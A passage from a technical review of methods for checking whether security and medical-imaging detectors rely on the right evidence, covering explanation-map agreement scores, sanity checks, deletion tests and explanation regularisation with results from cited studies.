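Malware has far fewer marked examples. Xuan and colleagues labelled 122 functions from only 18 projects, which is enough to identify a terrible detector but not to compare two reasonable ones. If a detector's map peaked on the right function in half of the cases where it could, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9 percentage points with 122 independent cases. But functions from the same project are likely to resemble each other, and if each project counted as a single case, the margin would be ±23 points.

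Incomplete expert reports on malware would be a problem for a root-cause test. Xuan and colleagues examined two samples that had such reports. If those reports were the ground truth, a model that named every technique the researchers confirmed would have a precision of only 25%. A missing root cause is also a problem for vulnerability detectors, but a security fix usually concerns one flaw, while a single piece of malware can do dozens of harmful things.

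An evaluator can avoid most of the labelling by measuring how much relevance an explanation assigns to each part of a file. The Windows program format specifies where the headers end and the code begins, so software can calculate these amounts for every file in a test set. An evaluator doesn't need to know what any particular program does to set, for example, a limit on relevance in the DOS header, which Demetrio and colleagues altered to evade MalConv.

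This wouldn't show that the detector had found the malicious behaviour. The code section is very large, and a detector could respond to harmless code within it. Malware authors also often compress or encrypt the main program, so the visible code may do little more than unpack it. Attributions are therefore more useful for finding that a malware detector uses forbidden evidence than for confirming that it uses the right evidence.

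### Forged images

Overlap rates for forged images can look impressive for reasons that have little to do with the detector. Imagine a study that computes two maps for each image and counts a success if either one overlaps the forged region. If each map overlapped the region in 58% of images, independently of the other, the success rate would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.58)^2 = 0.82$$

An 82% success rate under this rule would therefore reflect two fairly mediocre maps. If any overlap counts as success, a map can also succeed by covering most of the image. An evaluator should report each map's score separately, along with the score for a random map of the same size.

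Uluirmak and Kurban produced the strongest results from 2026 on maps of forged regions. They used exact masks and unforged controls, and found that even a detector trained on their benchmark did poorly on local edits.

Written explanations of deepfakes show a similar gap between verdicts and evidence. In *Look Before You Judge*, Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026) used TriDF, a deepfake benchmark, to test models that read an image and write a verdict with an explanation. They scored both the verdicts and the explanations. Coverage measures how much of the annotated evidence an explanation mentions. CHAIR measures how much of what the explanation mentions is unsupported, so a lower CHAIR score is better.

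| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Qwen3.5-9B had the second-highest accuracy of these four models, but its explanations missed nearly all of the annotated evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least accurate but mentioned almost six times as much of that evidence. Which model is better could depend on whether it is chosen for its verdicts or to support a forensic report. As with vulnerabilities, though, Qwen3.5-9B might have responded to the right part of the image and then described it badly.

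Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the evidence without retraining the models. Their method finds the areas of an image that get less of a model's attention when blurring removes fine detail, then has the model inspect each one before it gives a verdict. Accuracy rose for all five open models they tested, though only very slightly for Qwen3.5-9B.

Coverage didn't always rise with accuracy. MiMo-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.61 while its coverage fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Qwen3-VL-8B also became more accurate, but its explanations included less of the annotated evidence. MiMo-VL-7B's CHAIR stayed at 0.65, so its explanations seem to have included fewer signs of forgery overall, and those signs were apparently no more reliable. A deployment rule that required higher coverage would have rejected both changes, even though they improved accuracy.

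## Checking that an explanation reflects the model

A low agreement score can have three causes. The detector may have relied on the wrong evidence, the explanation method may have misreported what a sound detector relied on, or the annotators may have marked the wrong region. Suppose a C function calls both `strcpy` and `memcpy`, and only one of the calls overflows:

| Call that overflows | Call the annotators marked | Call the detector used | Call the map highlights | Agreement |
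|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | `strcpy` | `memcpy` | `memcpy` | Low |
| `strcpy` | `strcpy` | `strcpy` | `memcpy` | Low |
| `memcpy` | `strcpy` | `memcpy` | `memcpy` | Low |
| `strcpy` | `strcpy` | `memcpy` | `strcpy` | High |

A deployment gate should stop the detector in the top row and pass the detectors in the next two, but all three get the same score. The detector in the bottom row is the most dangerous for a buyer because it has the same fault as the one in the top row but passes. An explanation method that highlighted `strcpy` in every function, whatever the detector did, could produce this result.

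Evaluators can't look up the correct attribution for a real detector, so they have to check explanation methods indirectly. The available checks can expose a bad method, but an expert has to review the annotation again to find errors in it.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed saliency maps for a trained image classifier, randomised its weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals. In a second test, they trained another network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should also differ from the originals.

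Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. A map of edges could still get a good agreement score if the marked object had a sharp outline.

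As successive blocks of layers were given random weights, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed almost immediately, but their absolute values still outlined the bird in the photograph after several blocks. Each attribution includes the input's distance from the baseline as a factor, so the input's shape can remain visible whatever the gradients are. An agreement score based on absolute values would therefore partly measure that shape. Evaluators can check for this by also scoring the randomised network. If the trained detector scores 0.40 and the randomised one scores 0.35, very little of the score comes from what the detector learned.

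Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that returned random noise would pass, because it would produce a different map each time. The test has also drawn criticism, including in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022). The test is best used to reject methods, since a method that ignores the weights can't be used to certify a detector.

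### Planting a feature the model has to use

A harder test is to build a model whose evidence is known and see whether the explanation finds it. Adding a watermark to every positive image isn't enough, because the model might learn the real task and ignore the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by reassigning the labels. They kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then changed the images according to the new labels. A model that ignores the change can expect an accuracy of at most

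$$\max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, that is 50%. A model that reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the planted feature.

They trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, altering the images with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 networks passed 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered region, but none of the five explanation methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would have placed 40% there, so SHAP achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement over a uniform map.

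The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that a network had responded to a missing one. This is a bad sign for vulnerability detection, where the evidence may be a missing length check. The methods also weren't reliable at finding faint artefacts, which people are most likely to need help spotting.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer reached 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network had a much older design than CodeBERT, but the result is a good reason to distrust agreement scores based on attention until someone has run the same test on the detector being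 evaluated.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before developers analyse the actual model. For a vulnerability detector, an evaluator could label functions at random, rename one variable in those labelled vulnerable, and train a copy of the detector on them. If the explanation method put only 30% of its relevance on the renamed variable, the evaluator would have little reason to attribute a low agreement score to the real detector. A good result would be less conclusive, because the copy isn't the detector that will be deployed and a renamed variable is much simpler evidence than an overflow spread across several lines.

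### Deleting and inserting inputs

Deletion tests can examine the actual detector. The evaluator ranks the parts of an input by attribution, removes them from the top down, and records the detector's output. Let $p(q)$ be the predicted probability after removing the top fraction $q$ of the input. The deletion score is

$$\int_0^1 p(q)\,dq$$

In a deletion test, a low score is better because it means the prediction collapsed soon after the highest-ranked parts were removed. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a high score is better.

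Removing only one piece of duplicate evidence can mislead an evaluator. If a detector flags any function with at least one of two unsafe calls, and a function contains both, removing either call leaves the output unchanged, so each appears irrelevant on its own. The VPN classifier that kept working without its three most suspicious bytes had similar redundancy.

Removing evidence also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A function with blanked-out tokens isn't valid code, and a detector may change its output because the input is strange. The result can then depend on what the evaluator puts in the gap. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels either with zeros, the value of the background, or with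 a blurred version of the image:

| Network | Explanation method | Deletion score, zeros | Deletion score, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, went from clearly best to nearly worst. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros to blurring for wafer maps because blurring may leave part of a compact defect visible. That seems reasonable for wafers, but chest X-rays and source code have no equally natural blank value.

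One remedy is to retrain the model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The standard version removes the highest-ranked features from every image, retrains the model, and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. Many popular explanation methods did no better on this test than removing features at random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) think these results are partly due to a flaw in the test. The retrained model can learn from features that the original ignored, or from features with negative attributions, which stay in the image because they rank last. A faithful explanation would then score badly because the remaining features kept accuracy high.

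Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest. They can retrain only the model's final layer, which keeps it closer to the original and made the test about 100 times faster than full retraining in their setup. This is probably a fairer way to compare explanation methods, but as a deployment gate it still tests a different model from the one the developer wants to deploy.

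### Better agreement without clearly better faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and faithfulness on the same networks. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined brain tumours. They trained one network normally to recognise three types of tumour. They trained another to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when an image was flipped or cropped, without showing it the outlines.

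| Measure | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by image region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both agreement scores rose. Of the three faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and removal by region stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 across the five groups of patients, so these changes may be noise. The results support Akter and colleagues' conclusion that developers should report agreement and faithfulness separately. The experiment used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, so it can't show how often agreement and faithfulness diverge.

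The results for individual tumour types suggest a problem with the faithfulness measures themselves. For meningioma, the normally trained network's insertion score looks excellent (0.96) but its deletion score looks poor (0.69). For pituitary tumours, its insertion score looks poor (0.43) but its deletion score looks excellent (0.07). A network that tended to label badly damaged images as meningioma would produce this pattern whatever its heatmaps highlighted. This explanation is only a guess from the averages, but an evaluator could check it in minutes by giving the network a blank image.

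The pituitary tumour results also show how hard it is to identify the cause of a low agreement score. The normally trained network classified about 95% of these tumours correctly, but its heatmap peaked on the tumour in only 7% of cases. Earlier research found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The network may have relied on that information. Grad-CAM may also have missed evidence the network used, since its map for this network has only 12 by 12 cells. Replacing the tumour with healthy-looking tissue and checking whether the prediction changed would be more informative than another heatmap.

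### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give a security engineer contradictory accounts of the same output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) applied six methods to four detectors for Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable code, and compared the ten features each method ranked highest. For VulDeePecker, the vulnerability detector, the top ten differed from method to method, even though it reads only 50 tokens.

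In one example, the code copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated gradients highlighted the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source array. LIME highlighted the call to `memmove`, which does the copying, and gave `wmemset` a negative attribution. If annotators had marked the `memmove` line, VulDeePecker's agreement with them on this input would have been much higher when measured with LIME than with integrated gradients.

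A deletion test can eliminate weak explanation methods, but it doesn't show which of the remaining methods to believe. Averaged over the VulDeePecker dataset, LIME scored 0.571 and integrated gradients 0.574 (lower is better), while SHAP did much worse at 0.869. Two methods with nearly identical scores can still highlight different code, perhaps because the detector uses redundant evidence.

LIME's explanations also varied from run to run. When Warnecke and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same VulDeePecker inputs, fewer than half of the top ten features stayed the same on average. SHAP was about as unstable. They used 500 random changes per input for LIME, and using more should help but would take more computation. Averaging over a large test set also smooths out some of the noise in a mean agreement score, but it won't remove a bias, and noisy relevance values will usually pull a good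 detector's score towards chance.

Integrated gradients and LRP gave the same result every time and did well on the deletion tests, so Warnecke and colleagues recommend them when the evaluator has access to the model's weights. Repeatability alone proves little, because a method that always highlighted the first line of a function would also be repeatable. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) measured how stable SHAP explanations were for several network intrusion detectors, and cautions that a stable attribution doesn't prove that a model relies on appropriate features.

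The same method can also produce different explanations for equally accurate networks. In the wafer study, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 both had a balanced accuracy (average recall across the nine classes) of 0.901. Their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted the same quarter of a wafer and had almost no correlation with the defective pixels (0.037 and 0.015). An evaluator might conclude that both networks used the wrong evidence.

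The deletion tests suggest that the explanation was at fault instead. When deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, Grad-CAM did about as well as removing pixels in random order, which scored 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121. RISE, which hides random parts of an image 4,000 times and records the effect, scored better, at 0.091 and 0.130. The predictions therefore did depend on particular pixels, and Grad-CAM failed to find them, even though it had passed the randomisation test on other networks. RISE has an advantage in this comparison because it also replaces pixels with zeros, but that probably can't explain why Grad-CAM did no better than chance.

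Jia and colleagues also tested the four types of network on photographs of manufactured objects with marked defects. ViT-Tiny's explanations had the highest overlap with the marks (0.244) but the worst deletion score (0.770). ResNet18's had an overlap of 0.133 and the best deletion score (0.413). A gate based on overlap would have favoured ViT-Tiny, which was also the least accurate of the four. Each network was trained only once, so the result shows that the two scores can disagree but is little evidence of how often they do.

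### Attributions that can't answer the question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the trouble is unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that features which act separately get separate credit.

Take a model with one input, the brightness of a watermark. The baseline is 0 and the current value is 1. With a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0, whatever happens in between:

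| Output as brightness rises from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Does a small change at 1 affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | No |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then falls to 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then stays at 1 | 1 | No |

An attribution of zero is compatible with a model that ignores the watermark and with one that reacts strongly to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists for any model class flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks usually are. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model that responds to the feature, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one that doesn't. For any decision rule based only on these attributions,

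$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each and reaches the same limit.

One reply is that the attribution in the table correctly measures something else, the effect of removing the watermark altogether, which may be what an evaluator cares about. With more inputs, though, an attribution can get even this effect wrong. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gave the 3 no credit, yet setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

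Another reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, which trained detectors may not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on real data and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients did better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method they tried was comparable to chance. However, their image test evaluated individual pixels, while an agreement score adds up attributions over whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment may understate how well heatmaps would perform on a large lesion.

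Their solution is to state the question precisely and query the model many times. For example, an evaluator can run an intervention test on a watermark to find out whether a detector uses it. This works only for features that someone has thought of, and Zhou and colleagues point out that people use saliency maps because they can't anticipate every artefact. Saliency maps can suggest which features to test, but a deployment gate that requires only agreement with ground truth leaves out the intervention test.

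### Useful inputs that don't predict the label

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can give a good detector a low score if the detector uses a suppressor variable. This is an input that doesn't predict the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the problem for linear models of brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

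Suppose the brightness of a lesion on a scan is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the sign of disease and $d$ is how far the exposure of the scan differs from average. The background has brightness $x_2 = d$, which is unrelated to the disease. The best detector subtracts one from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

The detector recovers $s$ exactly, which it couldn't do from the lesion alone, but a radiologist would mark only the lesion. With $s = 1$, $d = 2$, and a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients gives the lesion 3 and the background −2. If the evaluator sets negative values to zero, relevance mass is 1.0, the highest possible score. If only the exposure changes, so that $d = -2$, the lesion gets −1 and the background gets 2, and relevance mass drops to 0 even though the detector is just as accurate.

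For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with a measure of how its input varies with the model's output. In the example, the background would get zero because exposure is unrelated to disease, and the map would match the radiologist's mark. But the map would also hide the detector's dependence on the background, which matters if a new scanner changes how lesion and background brightness are related. An evaluator who wants to know what the detector uses should keep the original attribution.

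The annotators could instead mark the background as permitted evidence, but they would have to know in advance that the detector needed it. An intervention test can confirm that changing the background changes the output, but a detector that used the background as a shortcut would also pass this test. To tell the two detectors apart, the evaluator could change the exposure of the whole scan. This would change the output of a detector that relied on background brightness alone, but not the output of the good detector, because the changes to lesion and background cancel out.

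## Training a detector to agree with the marked regions

If a low agreement score is due to the detector, the developer can remove the shortcut from the training data or add a training penalty for attribution outside the marked region. The score remains a fairly independent check on the result if the developer changes the data, whereas a penalty trains the detector to improve the score itself or something close to it.

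### Changing the data

A developer who suspects that CodeBERT flags functions because they call `memcpy` could add harmless functions that call it and vulnerable ones that don't to the training data, until the call no longer predicts the label. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes a general version of this. A person points out a feature that the model wrongly relied on, and software adds copies of the input with a different value for that feature. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or taken from another example of the same class, though the last wouldn't help against a shortcut that the whole class shares.

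This works with any classifier, including a decision tree. But the developer has to know what the shortcut is and be able to edit it without damaging the rest of the input. Such an edit is easy for a DOS header but hard for the exposure of an X-ray.

A developer who can't name the shortcut can obscure everything outside the marked region instead. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021) used this method to train detectors of fake irises, such as printed or plastic eyes held up to a scanner. The fewer annotators had marked a part of a training image, the more heavily the researchers blurred it. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) compared blurring with a training penalty on the same images. A DenseNet had an AUC of 0.881 after ordinary training, 0.890 with blurring and 0.929 with the penalty. Blurring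 destroys any useful evidence that annotators overlooked, whereas a penalty only discourages the network from using it.

### Adding a penalty

Researchers had used annotators' reasons to train an older type of classifier, the support vector machine, since at least 2007. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, extended the idea to any model with gradients by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if part $d$ of input $n$ is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. The loss is

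$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the irrelevant parts, and the third is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant areas rather than enlarge them in relevant ones because a confident model can have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

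They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. Randomising the squares is an intervention test, so the result shows that the network had stopped depending on them, which a better-looking map alone could not show.

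A developer can't set $\lambda_1$ by checking accuracy on validation data that contain the same shortcut, because accuracy might then be highest with $\lambda_1$ at zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. The method may not need many annotations. In a test with tiny coloured images, marking 50 of them (0.2% of the data) was enough to make a network switch to a different rule, as long as every training batch included marked images.

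A gradient penalty can miss a shortcut whose effect has levelled off, because the gradient there is zero and so is the penalty. The network may also replace one shortcut with another, as *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) warns. The paper reports that correcting for one shortcut in a set of images revealed a second, the images' dark corners.

Some later methods train the whole map to match the marked region. Baniecki and colleagues minimise

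$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\lVert g(f,x) - M(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $g(f,x)$ is the map of model $f$ for input $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $M(x)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. They set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose annotators mark five lines of a function and the detector relies on only one of them, so the map is 1 on that line and 0 everywhere else. The squared difference is 4, one for each marked line that the detector doesn't use. A penalty on irrelevant lines alone would be zero. If the developer only wants to keep the detector away from irrelevant code, matching the whole region asks for too much.

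### When the training helps on new data

Boyd and colleagues trained networks to match maps of what people found important. For faces, 363 online workers marked the areas that helped them tell real from synthetic. University students and staff did the same for irises, and the X-ray maps came from recordings of radiologists' eye movements. The training sets were small, with between 765 and 1,988 images, and most of the synthetic test faces came from generators that had supplied no training images. The researchers also tried several substitutes for the human maps. These are the AUCs for DenseNet, averaged over ten training runs:

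| Map used in training | Synthetic faces | Fake irises | Abnormal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
| Human | 0.714 | 0.929 | 0.762 |
| Automatic outline of the face, iris or chest | 0.615 | 0.900 | 0.739 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| Human, inverted | 0.460 | 0.823 | 0.444 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.754 | 0.848 | 0.726 |

For irises and X-rays, the table is reasonably good evidence that the location of the marks matters. The results for faces are harder to interpret. The central blob beat the human maps on all three networks, probably because software had already aligned and cropped the faces. Boyd and colleagues write that inverted maps did worse than ordinary training, but in their own figures for faces, inverted maps did better on two of the three networks. With Inception, they raised AUC from 0.555 to 0.662. Some of the benefit may therefore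 come from making a network concentrate on some region, whichever region it is. *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (2023) explores this idea by narrowing the network's saliency without any human maps.

Collecting more data can be a simpler remedy. Iris detectors trained the ordinary way matched the human-guided ones once they had about 2.5 times as many images, or roughly 2,000. The validation set held 23,312 labelled iris images, so a developer in the same position could have used some of those for training. Matching the human-guided detectors on X-rays took five to six times as much data. For faces, even ten times as much wasn't enough, probably because a detector learns little about new generators from more images made by familiar ones.

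A harder test using the same 765 iris images gave much less encouraging results. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, left one of seven attack types out of training and tested the detector on that type, with the cut-off set so that it wrongly rejected 1% of real irises. Detectors trained the ordinary way missed 78% of these unfamiliar attacks on average. Training with hand-drawn marks raised that miss rate by one to three percentage points, while training with eye-tracking maps lowered it by 8 to 11 points. The best version still missed 67%. Its effect also varied widely by attack type, cutting the miss rate for printouts from 55% to 19% but raising it from 23% to 39% for printouts of eyes wearing patterned contact lenses.

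Dowling and colleagues suggest that telling annotators to highlight five features may have made the hand-drawn marks worse. An annotator who had needed only two would have had to add three more. Marks that experts draw for an agreement test could have the same problem, and a developer who trained on them would be teaching the detector to use the extra features.

ALIGN, a method from Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, needs no annotators. It trains a second network to outline the part of each image that keeps the classifier confident in the correct answer, and trains the classifier's Grad-CAM maps to match those outlines. The researchers tested it on VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from four camera locations. The accuracies below come from training and testing on the same collection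 or location:

| Collection or location | Ordinary training | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 (VLCS) | 85.35% | 86.91% |
| LabelMe (VLCS) | 80.80% | 80.23% |
| Caltech101 (VLCS) | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| SUN09 (VLCS) | 80.87% | 82.54% |
| Location 38 (Terra Incognita) | 77.89% | 83.62% |
| Location 43 (Terra Incognita) | 76.35% | 72.47% |
| Location 46 (Terra Incognita) | 72.69% | 77.27% |
| Location 100 (Terra Incognita) | 88.47% | 90.54% |

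Hong and colleagues also trained on each VLCS collection and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations but did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. It averaged 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. Individual results ranged from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6, so their claim that ALIGN consistently outperforms other methods on new data is too strong. The paper gives no transfer results for Terra Incognita.

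ALIGN also probably can't remove a shortcut present throughout the training set, because the second network outlines whatever keeps the classifier confident, including the shortcut. Using fixed outlines from a general-purpose segmentation tool as the target instead lowered accuracy in six of the eight collections and locations, compared with leaving out the explanation term. Bad marks can therefore harm a detector as well as its score, which is a serious concern for a dataset with as many wrong labels as BigVul.

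### Two X-ray models with the same AUC

Baniecki and colleagues, whose retrained models for atelectasis had similar AUCs but very different hit rates, got an even clearer result for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest that contains the heart. They fine-tuned two copies of one DenseNet on 668 X-rays that radiologists had marked, inverting the masks for one copy, then tested them on separate X-rays:

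| Model | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained to highlight the marked region | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained to highlight everything else | 0.87 | 0.00 |

They trained each model only once, but the test set contained 109 X-rays with the condition, so the gap between the two hit rates is too large to be explained by chance. AUC again did not predict where a model's map would peak, and a developer can evidently push the agreement score almost to its maximum or minimum.

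Both copies improved on the original's AUC, so the improvement can't have come from better agreement. The additional training itself is a likelier cause, since about 45% of the 668 X-rays showed the condition, compared with 3% of the original training set. A third copy with the same additional training and no explanation term would have shown whether this was the cause.

The experiment doesn't show whether the two copies relied on different evidence. After its last convolutional layer, DenseNet averages each grid of features over all positions and computes its output only from those averages. A grid with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with 0, 0, 0 and 4, so swapping them moves the peak of the map without changing the output. Each cell can also draw on a large part of the image. Training could therefore, in principle, move the peak while the network went on using the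 same part of the X-ray, so the copy with a hit rate of 0.00 may still have relied on the heart.

Other explanation methods were harder to influence through training. The researchers repeated the experiment with four methods and three types of network, and the average gap in relevance mass between the two copies never exceeded 0.174. For LRP it was close to zero, though they acknowledge that training against LRP worked poorly, and a more determined developer might do better. The training also reduced accuracy in some combinations. With integrated gradients on a DenseNet without pre-training, the copy trained to highlight the marked regions had an AUC of 0.759, while the other had only 0.605. Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately to make a model look sounder than it is.

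### Whether the evidence changed or only the map

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied this question in classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They trained the classifiers' attributions to match words marked as reasons for the label, then used several attribution methods to measure the agreement. The scores below are AUCs, in percent, for how well the attributions separate marked words from unmarked ones, where 50 is chance. The last column averages F1 over four other sets of reviews.

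| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Strict limit on Attention Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |

The ordinary penalty greatly changed the attention score but barely affected the others. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the penalty, because the network rearranged its last layer and left the earlier ones mostly unchanged. F1 on other reviews still rose slightly, mainly because fewer training runs went badly. So better results on new data don't prove that a penalty worked as its designers intended.

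In the bottom row, the researchers forced the network to match the marked words under Attention Rollout, which covers every layer. All the other attribution scores rose too, which suggests that the network relied more on the marked words. But F1 fell by about two points, perhaps because some unmarked words were useful. A developer who has to reach a high score would have good reason to prefer the penalty that changes only the map.

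*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) found that using one explanation method to correct models that relied on known shortcuts restored their accuracy, but other explanation methods still showed them relying on the wrong features. Using several methods at once reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Whatever form the gate takes, an agreement score is weaker evidence once a developer has trained for it, so the assessor needs tests that the training didn't target. Annotations the developer has never seen can show whether agreement extends beyond the inputs used in training. But they wouldn't have distinguished a real change from a cosmetic one in the X-ray experiment, because the test images were already new to the models. The assessor should also compute the score with an explanation method that wasn't used in training, preferably one that covers the whole network. Even then, better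 agreement need not mean a more faithful explanation, as the brain tumour study illustrates.

The assessor therefore also needs intervention tests. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, an assessor could replace the central chest with normal-looking tissue and measure how far each copy's output falls, then alter an area of the same size elsewhere as a control. If both copies respond similarly, the training probably changed only their heatmaps. A developer could train for this test too, but would have to change how the detector responds to altered X-rays, not just its heatmaps.

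## Whether agreement predicts errors after deployment

An agreement score could be useful after deployment in two ways. It could show which of several detectors will perform best on new data, which is required for a deployment gate. It could also show that a particular output is probably wrong, which is what a doctor looking at a heatmap hopes to learn.

Agreement can help people choose between detectors even when it doesn't help them catch individual errors. Suppose detector A always responds to the lesion on an X-ray and makes mistakes only when a lesion is faint or looks like something else. Detector B always responds to a hospital's text marker. A's heatmaps highlight the lesion whether its decision is right or wrong, so they don't help a doctor catch its errors. But A would have much higher mean agreement than B, and would probably do better at a hospital with different markers. Researchers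 have tested heatmaps much more thoroughly as a warning about single decisions than as a way to choose between detectors.

### How closely heatmaps match radiologists' marks

A hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how well experts would do on the same images. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven explanation methods with experts on ten types of finding in X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists marked the ground-truth regions, and a separate group marked the same X-rays independently. Of the methods, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best.

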